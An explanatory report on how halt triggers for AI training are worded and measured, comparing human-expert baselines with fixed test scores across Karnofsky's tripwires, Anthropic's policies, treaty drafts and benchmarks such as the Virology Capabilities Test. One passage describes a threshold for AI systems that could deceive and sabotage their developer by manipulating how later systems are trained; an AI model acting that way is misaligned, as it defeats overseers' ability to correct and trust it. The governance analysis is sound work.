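# Human-expert baselines and fixed scores as reference points for AI halt triggers

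## What is a halt trigger, and what can it be measured against?

A halt trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that obliges AI developers or states to stop or suspend training once an AI system meets it. During training, developers build up a model's abilities by adjusting its weights, the many numbers inside it. Halting training keeps more capable systems from being built, whereas a ban on release would only keep them from the public. Negotiators could tie the halt to the amount of computing power a developer uses, without testing the model. But a halt tied to what the system can do needs a reference point, which in practice is either human performance or a fixed score. A human-relative trigger takes effect when a system matches or beats a stated group of people, such as professional virologists. A fixed-score trigger takes effect when a system reaches a stated result on a stated test,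 regardless of how people score on it.

Halt triggers are part of a broader class of promises called if-then commitments. The fullest early account of these is a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published it in September 2024. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not. Karnofsky calls X a "tripwire" capability.

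Karnofsky's main example of a tripwire is a model that can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person he has in mind has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no deep expertise. The model reaches the tripwire if its advice gives that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. From then on, the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must guard the weights well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer who can't do both should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development as soon as warning signs appear.

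So the halt in his scheme is a fallback in case the safeguards aren't ready. Rival states could sign a blunter agreement in which the halt itself is the "then".

This form is attractive because people who disagree about the future can still agree to it. Someone who expects the capability next year can expect safeguards then, and someone who thinks it will never arrive has promised little beyond some testing. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published policies roughly of this kind by the time Karnofsky wrote. Such a commitment depends on both parties being able to tell when X has arrived, and Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a given model has it.

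### The capability, the test and the mark

Discussions of halt triggers often fail to distinguish between the capability people fear, the test used as a proxy for it, and the score on that test at which someone has to act.

In the weapons example, the capability is what determined novices could do if they had the model and tried. Nobody can test this directly, because people would have to make and release weapons. Karnofsky describes several substitutes, starting with the closest. Researchers can give novices laboratory tasks that are as hard as the real ones but use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. They can have a human expert play a future model over a chat channel, see where the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into questions for automatic testing. Or they can quiz the model on chemistry and biology, which was the usual practice in 2024.

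Quizzes of this sort are deliberately easier than the feared task. A model that fails one almost certainly couldn't coach a weapon-maker, but little follows from a pass. The quizzes can therefore provide reassurance, but they are awkward as halt triggers, which take effect on a pass. A trigger based on an easy quiz could stop training over a model that couldn't guide anyone through laboratory work. Karnofsky deliberately accepts some risk of acting too early as a buffer, so that safeguards are required when results suggest the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

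He tried to narrow the gap a few months later. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one of them an amateur, with only the model as guide, would have to finish a harmless piece of laboratory work that is as hard as making such a weapon. A model might pass even that and still add little danger outside the laboratory. His answer is that no practical way of finding out would then remain, so developers should arguably assume a strong possibility of the capability and act on it. That seems right as far as it goes, though it makes the decision rest on a judgement about risk as well as on a measurement. (He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.)

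A test result also depends on who runs the test and how. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a system's best performance, for example by trying different prompts or training it further on similar tasks. The harness is the software around the model during the test, which controls its tools, memory, number of attempts and time limit. Weak elicitation or a poor harness can make a dangerous model look harmless. A model can also look more capable than it is if its training data included the test questions, or similar ones, and it answers from memory. Two honest laboratories can therefore report different scores for the same model on the same questions, apart from any disagreement about where the threshold should be.

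The cut score is the point on the test's scale at which the system meets the trigger. A human-relative trigger and a fixed-score trigger can share the same feared capability and the same test, and differ only in the cut score. Even simple quizzes tend to have cut scores based on human performance. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, for example, a model does "relatively poorly" when it does worse than a human who has no access to state-of-the-art language models.

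### An older version of the choice

Educational testers have debated much the same question since the 1960s. During the Second World War, the American psychologist Robert Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews. According to James Popham's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014), an article for teachers, Glaser interpreted each trainee's score by comparing it with those of earlier trainees, the "norm group". This suited the military, which had limited places and wanted the best applicants. After the war Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which pupils work through material in small steps and must get each step right before the next. It worked so well that almost everybody scored near the top, and comparing pupils with one another was no longer informative. In a 1963 article he proposed comparing each pupil with a described body of skill or knowledge instead.

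*Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (Dziuban and Vickery, 1973) distinguishes norm-referenced tests, which compare a person with others who took the same test, from criterion-referenced tests, which compare a person with a standard set beforehand. Popham illustrates this with a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. On the criterion-referenced reading, a pupil who gets 90% right has mastered 90% of the list. The same pupil might be at the 78th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well the norm group spells.

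For AI, a human-relative trigger is norm-referenced and a fixed-score trigger is criterion-referenced, though unusually the norm group consists of people and the test-taker is an AI system. AI tests also have the crowding at the top that bothered Glaser. AI researchers call a test saturated when the best systems score near the maximum, so that it no longer tells them apart. A saturated test can still show that a system scored above 60%, but it can't show which of two very strong performers is ahead.

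Popham argues that the labels describe how people read a score, not the test itself. A school district might write a mathematics test to check three skills, and a few years later compile tables that rank each pupil against earlier ones, without changing the questions. Angoff (1974), in *Criterion-Referencing, Norm-Referencing, and the SAT*, made the same point about the American college admission test, whose scores can reasonably be read both ways without conflict. He also noted that a measure must be stable to be useful, whether it is the SAT scale or the inch. For halt triggers, this means that one sitting of one test can serve both kinds of mark, but neither is much use if the scale changes.

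The word "criterion" has been used in two senses, and the difference affects what anyone can learn from a fixed score. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, quotes Glaser's article at length to show that Glaser rarely, if ever, meant a pass mark. Glaser imagined a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance, with each point tied to particular things a person at that level can do. According to Glass, other writers confused this with the separate advice that teachers should state a minimum acceptable performance, and "criterion" came to mean the cut-off. Popham, whom Glass names as the main source of the confusion, accepts some of the blame but traces part of the confusion to Glaser's own text.

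A cut-off with no such continuum behind it means little. Glass takes two questions from a reading test, both meant to check whether second-graders recognise the "ir" spelling. In the norm population, 56% of the children could pick out "firm" and 88% "girl". Requiring eight correct answers out of ten would be harsh with questions like "firm" and lenient with questions like "girl", though both nominally test the same skill. A halt trigger such as "scores at least 40% on test T" has the same weakness. Both sides can check it, but it indicates danger only if someone has worked out what a system scoring 40% can do.

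### Three ways to compare a system with people

"As good as a human expert" sounds like one condition, and there are at least three experiments that could stand behind it.

The most direct way to compare an AI system with human experts is to give both the same task. The experts' measured performance is the human baseline. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, puts the same laboratory questions to virologists and models.

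Another type of experiment measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. In Karnofsky's idealised weapons experiment, for example, one group of novices gets basic equipment, search engines, textbooks and the model, and a control group gets everything except the model. The model is not tested against a person, and no expert is needed, although Karnofsky suggests also running the study with a human expert as adviser to get a benchmark for the AI. He wants to know whether the novices with the model succeed reasonably often and whether they outperform the control group. Success in more than 10% of attempts would be a fixed score, and beating the control group is a human-relative mark, so a single experiment can raise the choice between the two kinds of trigger.

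The remaining comparison treats the system as a replacement for a worker. For research on AI itself, Karnofsky's candidate tripwire is a system that can do all the tasks of the major capability research teams at a top AI company, or the equivalent, for a similar total cost, including salaries, benefits and computing. A system that did the same work at ten times the cost would not qualify.

These comparisons can easily disagree. A model might outscore virologists on written questions but be little help to a novice who can't describe what has gone wrong in the dish. A model well below the experts might still give a novice substantial uplift, because the novice starts from almost nothing. A model could also beat researchers on each separate task yet replace them poorly, if much of their job is deciding over several months which tasks are worth doing. Karnofsky grants that research work is hard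 to evaluate without letting it run for months. A treaty that used only the term "expert-level" would leave the parties free to pick whichever experiment suited them.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct comparison finds experts averaging 40% on a test and a model scoring 45%. One draft of a halt trigger says "beats the experts" and another says "scores at least 40%". The model meets both, so it makes no difference here which draft the parties signed.

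Suppose (a) that a year later the testers bring the experts back and let them use the AI tools they work with by then, and the experts average 60%. Or suppose instead (b) that the testers replace the original test with a harder one, on which the experts average 20% and the model 25%.

| Situation | Experts' average | Model's score | "Beats the experts" | "Scores at least 40%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
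| At the start | 40% | 45% | met | met |
| (a) Experts retested with AI tools | 60% | 45% | not met | met |
| (b) Harder test | 20% | 25% | met | not met |

The model is the same in every row. In (a), the human experts improved, so the model fell from above the threshold to below it, though it is no less able to help a weapon-maker. One could defend that outcome on the grounds that better-equipped experts are also better at defence, but this would have to be argued. In (b), only the measurement changed.

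A fixed-score trigger names its test, so the 45% on the old test would still count in (b). The threshold becomes a problem if the parties have to retire the old test, because it has saturated or its questions have leaked, and someone applies the same 40% to the new one. They would instead need to find the score on the new test that matches 40% on the old. They could do this by running older models on both tests and comparing the results. They could also lower the threshold to 20%, because the experts scored 40% on the old test and 20% on the new one, but the trigger would then depend on a human baseline, which a fixed score was supposed to avoid.

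Fixed scores are often based on how people performed. When California introduced an exam that let pupils over 16 leave high school early, officials set the pass mark at the 50th percentile of graduating seniors. Arizona required a reading level of "9.0 grade-equivalent units", which is by definition the median score of ninth-graders in September, though it looks like a description of skill. Glass calls this pure norm-referencing, and a mild embarrassment to people who had been attacking norm-referenced tests. The 40% in the invented example could easily have the same origin, if the drafters tested some experts, got an average of 40%, and wrote that into the text.

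If the experts scored 40%, then "at least 40%" and "at least as good as the experts were when we tested them" are the same trigger. In practice, a fixed score of this sort differs from a human-relative trigger only if someone measures the people again. A drafter can explicitly rule that out with a pinned baseline, which is a human baseline tied to a stated date or dataset and not measured again. Karnofsky does something close to this in his tripwire for state weapons programmes, where he compares the AI with what a well-resourced team of top experts could do "as of 2023".

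## How have proposed triggers been worded?

Real texts are longer than the two invented drafts in the worked example, and they rarely name a test, whereas both drafts relied on one that the parties had already chosen. The texts differ in which group of people they compare AI systems with, and some make no comparison with people. Only some tie the comparison to a date. Many texts that read like halt triggers require only safeguards.

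### Karnofsky's six tripwires

When Karnofsky published his sketch of tripwires in December 2024, most existing thresholds came from AI companies, which had not explained how they chose them. He didn't fault them, since thorough research could have taken years while the technology kept advancing, but he set out his own criteria. A tripwire should correspond to a plausible way of causing large harm, with either a non-trivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguards should be difficult enough to need planning in advance. The capability should also be testable in principle and might arrive fairly soon.

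Six capabilities made his list.

| Capability | Key words | Compared with | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical or biological weapons | advises a non-expert "as effectively as a human expert" | an expert adviser | none |
| Advanced chemical or biological weapons | lifts state programmes to what "a well-resourced team of top experts could" do | a team of top experts | 2023 |
| Cyber operations | lifts a moderately resourced state to "par with" top-tier intelligence services | those services | none |
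| Software vulnerabilities | "dramatically accelerating the rate of discovery" | the existing rate of discovery | none |
| Persuasion | "dramatically increasing the cost-effectiveness of professionalized persuasion" | professional campaigns, per dollar spent | none |
| AI research | does all the work of a top company's research teams at similar cost, or causes "a dramatic acceleration" in progress | research staff, or a past pace of progress | 2022–2024, for the pace only |

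Every row compares AI with people or with something people had achieved. Karnofsky mostly chose capabilities that some humans already have, because he wanted to avoid speculating about systems that could affect the world in arbitrary ways. He instead asked what risks would follow if a system had the skills of a particular kind of human expert and someone could copy it, run it at scale and give it to many users. He assumed that the system would work like a remote employee, writing code and using the internet but without being physically present.

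A model that only matches human experts' knowledge of chemical or biological weapons is fairly clearly dangerous. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and even fewer of them would want to, but the model would give everyone with access to it an expert adviser.

This is a good reason to describe the capability in human terms, but a weaker reason to let the threshold move whenever human performance does. If experts become better advisers over the next five years, a novice will still need the same amount of help to make the same weapon. Karnofsky's wording for basic weapons partly allows for this, because it also requires the advice to give the novice a substantial chance of success, which doesn't depend on how good experts are. But a model might help novices build a working weapon while still giving worse advice than a leading specialist would. Read literally, the tripwire would not cover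 that model, which can't be what he intended. A treaty drafter would probably do better to keep the requirement about the chance of success and use the expert only as an illustration.

Karnofsky's vulnerability tripwire uses a rate instead of an expert baseline because he has in mind a system far beyond the best humans in a narrow area. He would give vulnerability researchers early access to the model and see how much faster they found and exploited flaws. He offers only example figures for what counts as "dramatic" and says parties could adjust them to their own tolerance for risk, so two rival states would have to negotiate the number.

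Only two of the six tripwires include a date. Karnofsky picked 2022–2024 as the baseline for AI progress because investment and progress were high in those years and good data exist. The cyber tripwire has no date, and another difficulty is that top intelligence services don't publish what they can do. His proposed test partly avoids this problem by using attacks comparable to ones that top-tier programmes have carried out. The real baseline is therefore the historical record, which the tripwire doesn't mention.

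### Limit evals as a supplement to the wording

Karnofsky paired the tripwires with limit evals because he thought the companies' wording left too much room for interpretation. One limit eval is the guided laboratory task for amateurs. For advanced weapons, he would recruit people who resemble the staff of a second-tier state programme and set them safe tasks that normally need top-tier expertise. He cites as a precedent the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists fresh from their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon with basic support and no classified information.

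For cyber operations, experts of a similar level would use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part. They would leave sensitive data alone and report how they got in. For persuasion, a specialist would design the best possible AI-run campaign. Researchers would then randomly assign volunteers to that campaign or to traditional methods, and compare how far each group's stated positions or planned votes shifted. For AI research, Karnofsky suggests testing models on realistic tasks and watching for a general acceleration in AI performance.

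A limit eval can partly substitute for a named test. It specifies the kind of task, the kind of participant and the help participants can have, but leaves the exact questions to be decided later. Developers can also build cheaper tests from it, if they can argue that a model that fails the cheaper test would also fail the limit eval.

It doesn't determine how well the comparison group will do, though. In the weapons experiment, the control group still has search engines and other public resources. If those improve between experiments, the control group will probably improve too, and the same model will then show less uplift. Companies faced the same problem when drafting their frameworks.

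### From "other means" to a 2023 world

Karnofsky quotes three early company thresholds for biological or other weapons, which the companies published in 2023 and 2024 and have since replaced. Google's threshold applied to a model that significantly enabled a non-expert to develop known biological threats, and so increased their ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means". OpenAI's applied to "meaningfully improved assistance" that would let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a weapon. Anthropic's compared the risk with "today's baseline level of risk" from sources like search engines and textbooks.

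All three thresholds were about uplift, and none of them named a test. Their weak point is the baseline the model has to improve on. "Other means" could include a rival company's model released a month earlier. If every new model adds only a little to the ones already available, an industry could reach a dangerous level without any single model crossing the threshold. Anthropic's "today's" was better, but it's unclear whether it means the day Anthropic wrote the policy or the day someone applies it.

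Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A system meets the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them. It meets the second if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

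Anthropic describes the users as a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. With the model, the team could do the whole job, from designing the agent to dispersing it. Otherwise it would have to recruit one of a small number of "world-leading specialists", perhaps a few hundred people worldwide. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has access only to the best AI models as of 2023.

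Suppose a model from 2025 could already do most of the specialist's job. By 2026 a team with that model would no longer need to recruit the specialist, so a new model could do the entire job without changing whom the team had to hire. Anthropic's footnote avoids this problem by comparing the team with one that has only 2023 tools, though it sets no date for the specialists. Karnofsky's "as of 2023" has much the same effect, since top experts in 2023 could only use the tools that existed then, but he also sets a date for the experts.

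Anthropic also has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for deception. The concern is that such a system could sabotage its developer's work, for instance by manipulating how the company trains later systems. Neither a human baseline nor a test score would be enough to decide whether a system meets this threshold, because a moderately capable system with broad access might meet it when a more capable one kept in isolation would not.

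### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

The comparison with human researchers has changed more often. In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). A system reached one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the other if it caused a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", roughly the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently developers use it.

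In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the entry-level researcher threshold, even though every large laboratory employs such researchers for comparison. Ruling it out also took more subjective assessments than Anthropic would like. The company replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

The July 2026 text drops the reference to junior staff and sets a much higher bar. Anthropic will now treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs", which it defines as within a factor of five. This cost condition is looser than Karnofsky's, which requires similar total costs. A system that replaced the whole research staff at three times the cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but arguably not his.

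The comparison group is also odd from a rival's point of view because it consists of one company's employees. Its membership changes with every hire, and outsiders can't observe the employees' work. Anthropic can presumably judge this better than anyone else, but a foreign government would have to take its word.

A system can also meet the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automated research could plausibly account for much of that doubling. As an example, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Two normal years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means getting that gain in one year. This is different from doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed progress up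 by much less.

Anthropic added this explanation in April because the policy's February wording was ambiguous. It had described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", and within a few weeks readers pointed out that this could refer either to the capabilities of AI systems or to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. Those readers had little to gain from the ambiguity, but a government that wanted to keep training would have had a strong reason to insist on whichever reading let it continue.

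The July definition drops the years 2018–2024. It requires a rate of progress double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. This fits the aim of comparing AI-driven with human-driven progress better than calendar years do, but it is harder to check, because the parties would first have to agree on when AI's contribution became significant. Karnofsky's reference period of 2022–2024 avoids that argument, although his parties would still have to agree on how to measure progress.

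Anthropic doesn't name a test for any of these thresholds, and says it can't yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will decide them. A few developers' commitments have used fixed scores instead, including Anthropic's in 2023 and later ones by Magic and xAI. But vagueness is common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' published policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest with 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions.

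Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models. This reference point is neither a human baseline nor a fixed score, and it has the same flaw as "other means". If each company needs only to be no worse than the others, they can all lower their standards together.

Vague wording now also has legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

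### Texts written for states

Companies can rewrite their own thresholds, as Anthropic has done several times. States that sign a treaty need the other side's consent to change its thresholds, so they have more reason to get the wording right at the start.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) contains a complete draft treaty with two bans. The first covers "human-level artificial intelligence", defined as AI that "achieves human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks" and isn't limited to a narrow domain. This ban also covers superintelligence, defined as AI that "exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains", and other highly dangerous systems. The second ban covers any system above a compute limit, initially 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs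 during training.

In the human-level definition, Miotti doesn't say whether "human-level" refers to an average adult or a specialist, how many tasks make "a wide variety", or which year's humans count, and he doesn't name a test. One government could argue that ordinary chatbots met the definition years ago, and another that nothing will meet it until a machine can do every office job. Under the draft, they would consult each other and settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means.

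Timing is also a problem, because a halt trigger takes effect once a system has shown the capability, while this clause forbids states from letting anyone develop such a system. By the time testers could establish that a system was human-level, the state responsible would already have broken the treaty. To comply, a government would have to predict the result of training before it finished, and the compute limit is the only practical guide in the draft. Miotti's provisions for inspection and emergency shutdown also rely mostly on that limit. For example, states would declare where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips, and would practise stopping a training run before or just after it crossed the limit.

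*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses similar comparisons with humans to explain its purpose, but not to set its main limit on training. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The paper proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop AI development before anyone builds systems with human-level general intelligence that could automate AI research. The coalition would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

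Scher and colleagues define general intelligence as human-level performance "across all cognitive domains", whereas Miotti requires it only across a wide variety of tasks. A system that matched people at most intellectual work but was very bad at some of it would be illegal under Miotti's clause but wouldn't meet Scher and colleagues' definition. Rival governments are unlikely to agree on what "human-level" covers more easily than these two groups, which both want a halt.

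Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most set their thresholds in training compute. One exception, from the campaign group PauseAI, combined a compute limit with other measures, including capabilities "expected to exceed GPT-4". An older AI system has an advantage over human experts as a reference point, because a stored copy of it doesn't improve. But GPT-4 only marks a level that AI had reached when PauseAI wrote the proposal, and whether a system matches it is weak evidence of how dangerous that system is. PauseAI noted that capabilities are hard to predict and that this threshold might be hard to enforce.

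After their review, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would use a compute threshold only to select models for testing. Government AI safety institutes would test any model above the threshold at intervals during its development. If the institutes determined that a model posed an "unacceptable risk", the signatory states would have to make sure that its development paused. To be effective, the treaty would need the participation of both the United States and China.

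The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues contains no human baseline or test score. They consider AI evaluation too immature to rely on alone; for example, small changes to a prompt can significantly change a system's results. They also report researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that testers start with evidence that would persuade any policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with the model's help. The institutes could therefore still consider comparisons with people as evidence, even though the treaty text does not include them.

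Under this arrangement, any dispute would probably be about the institutes rather than the score. An institute might have the access and security clearance to test only models developed in its own country, so each side would have to accept the other's findings. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. The wording is also unclear about what happens if an institute is unsure. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause arises only if they determine that it does. One government could therefore say that training must stop and another that it may continue.

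### Which texts would stop training?

| Text | Reference point | Date | Test named | Once met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | help given to people with basic technical training | none | no | safeguards |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | world-leading specialists | 2023, for AI tools | no | safeguards |
| Anthropic, AI research | its own research staff, or progress without significant AI help | none | no | safeguards and reporting |
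| Miotti, capability clause | "human-level performance" | none | no | ban |
| Miotti, compute clause | 10²⁴ operations | yearly review | not needed | ban |
| Scholefield and colleagues | safety institutes' judgement of risk | none | no | pause |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | revisable | not needed | ban |

The only texts in the table that specify a human baseline in detail require safeguards rather than a halt. The texts that would stop training use compute or an institute's judgement as the trigger, except for Miotti's capability clause, which is the vaguest of all. This may be partly because companies have specialists who think about particular threats, while treaty drafters think about enforcement.

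Anthropic once came closer, with a conditional halt much like Karnofsky's fallback. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023 committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. A later edition, also now superseded, allowed the company to deploy or store a model that had passed a threshold once the required safeguards were in place. If it couldn't put them in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

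Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, it recommends that the developer of any system that meets the AI research threshold make a strong argument that users, thieves, employees and the system itself won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, because a company that paused alone might leave the field to less careful ones. It has made some commitments that apply when it can be confident competitors are doing the same, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, most companies likewise used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it wasn't clear who would make the final decision.

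Some proposals would give that decision to governments. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Under these principles, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, regulators could block a company's internal training as well as its commercial releases if they deemed the risk unacceptable. As in the conditional treaty, the reference point is an official judgement of risk, but under domestic law.

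All three interstate texts are researchers' proposals, and none is in force. Scholefield and colleagues observed in 2025 that many existing international initiatives relied on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Scher and colleagues acknowledged the same year that the political will for an agreement like theirs did not yet exist.

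## How is a human-expert baseline made?

The texts above describe their experts but include no measurements of them. Turning "as good as an expert virologist" into a number requires deciding who counts as an expert, finding and paying some, choosing their questions, deciding what tools and how much time they get, marking the answers, and reducing their scores to one figure. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the choice of how to reduce the scores was alone enough to change the expert level by 23 points.

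The Virology Capabilities Test involved most of these decisions. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, published it with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

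### Who counts as an expert?

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average, to write the questions. The recruiters sent emails and also talked to dozens of people at a virology conference. They found talking in person much easier than explaining the project to strangers in writing.

Some of these writers probably took the test as well. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that the experts answered questions they had not helped write or review. That precaution makes sense only if some of them had written or reviewed other questions. It keeps people from recalling their own answers, but someone who has written for a test still knows what its questions are like. If the overlap affected the human scores, it probably raised them a little.

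Neither account gives the number of test-takers. Between them, they report that six models beat 53%, 67%, 75%, 81%, 89% and 94% of the experts. The smallest group that could produce all six percentages is 36 people, so the baseline probably rests on a few dozen virologists. (AI Frontiers puts o3 in the 95th percentile, where SecureBio has 94%.)

So "expert" here seems to mean a working laboratory virologist, often one fairly early in their career. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers instead to world-leading specialists. People would call both groups "expert virologists", but a model that outperforms the first may fall well short of the second. *BetterBench* (2024) gives a test full marks for its human comparison only if the test's makers explain how they measured human performance and whether the people were average or expert. That is a sensible minimum, but a treaty would also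 have to specify the kind of expert.

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to predict the results of recently published experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. They kept the baseline group separate from the people who wrote the 405 questions. In the baseline group, 74.4% had doctorates, 17.9% master's degrees and 7.7% bachelor's degrees. A third came from the United States, and others from Argentina, the United Kingdom, Mexico and Colombia. These percentages fit a group of 39 people.

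The questions cover 33 subfields, so 39 people can't include many specialists in each. Sehwag and colleagues matched people to questions by field, but they list zoology among the specialities of the people who answered questions on lasers and on particle physics. The zoologist may have had a second field. The experts got about 20% right, while the models ranged from 14% to 26%. Predicting the results of new experiments is hard for anyone, but loose matching could also explain some of the experts' low score.

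In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) chose their experts more narrowly. Their test measures part of what AI researchers call research taste, namely how well someone designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results. They recruited 24 people, each with research experience directly related to the task they would attempt. The recruits had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the University of Oxford. At least two people attempted each of the eight tasks.

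Before starting, each recruit spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short review of it. The median recruit worked for 67 hours. Counting salaries at $119 an hour, an attempt cost $9,123 on average. The 24 attempts, roughly three per task, cost about $219,000 in total. Such costs probably help explain why so many human baselines come from short quizzes.

Experts' pay and preparation affect the baseline. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, warn that researchers who don't draw out people's best performance will get an artificially low baseline. A model can then look more dangerous than it is, and a human-relative trigger would stop training too early. A government would therefore gain from using tired, badly paid experts if it wanted a halt, or from hiring the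 best if it wanted training to continue.

### Which questions do they get, and with what help?

SecureBio's 68 contributors wrote more than 500 questions, drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing who the other was. Non-experts tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and SecureBio dropped any that they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. (AI Frontiers counts 57 contributors, possibly because some people's questions didn't survive the review.)

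Removing questions that a non-expert could look up makes a test harder for experts too. The virologists could use the internet during the test, but SecureBio had already removed many of the questions where it would have helped them most.

Each virologist answered only questions about methods they had named among their strongest, while the models answered every question, so the two headline scores, 22.1% and 43.8%, come from different sets of questions. The 94% figure is a better comparison because it is based on o3 and each virologist answering the same questions.

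One could argue for testing the experts on every question, because a novice can ask a model about any step of a project, while a human adviser would be strong on some steps and weak on others. SecureBio didn't do this, which made the baseline harder to beat. The leading models still outscored most of the experts, so that finding doesn't depend on SecureBio's choice, although the size of the gap does.

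Fair conditions can differ between tests. Sehwag and colleagues turned off web search for the models because the experiments had already been published and a model could have looked up the results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave people and models the same assistant, an AI coding agent that ran the experiments they described. Both sides had one specialised chip and up to 40 hours of computing, spread over at most 120 hours. The people couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, a rule that will be harder to defend as experts come to rely on such tools.

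Even identical conditions can suit one side better. In *TasteVal*, an automated monitor rejected experiment proposals that were too vague or too detailed. It rejected 5.6 proposals per run in the best human attempts and about 0.5 per run from Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Across all human attempts, the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing time and the last ten, so people were evidently still learning to use the system. Jaffe and Sherburn don't regard this as clear evidence that the system held the experts back, because a rejected proposal used none of their computing time.

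The time allowed can even change whether AI agents or human experts score higher. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, AI agents outscored human experts when both had two hours. The experts were narrowly ahead when both had eight hours, and further ahead with longer time limits. The same agents would therefore have met a halt trigger worded as "outperforms expert AI researchers" at two hours but not at eight.

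Those agents are now old, and newer models don't show the same reversal on *TasteVal*. Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much less computing a model needs than the best expert to reach the same result, so a multiplier of 2 means it needs half as much. When they recalculated the results as if every attempt had stopped earlier, Opus 5.5 had a multiplier between 2.0 and 2.4 at every cut-off of ten hours or more. They found no clear evidence that more computing time would put the experts ahead again. These tasks still give quick, clear feedback, and RE-Bench-style reversals may depend on such feedback less than open-ended research does.

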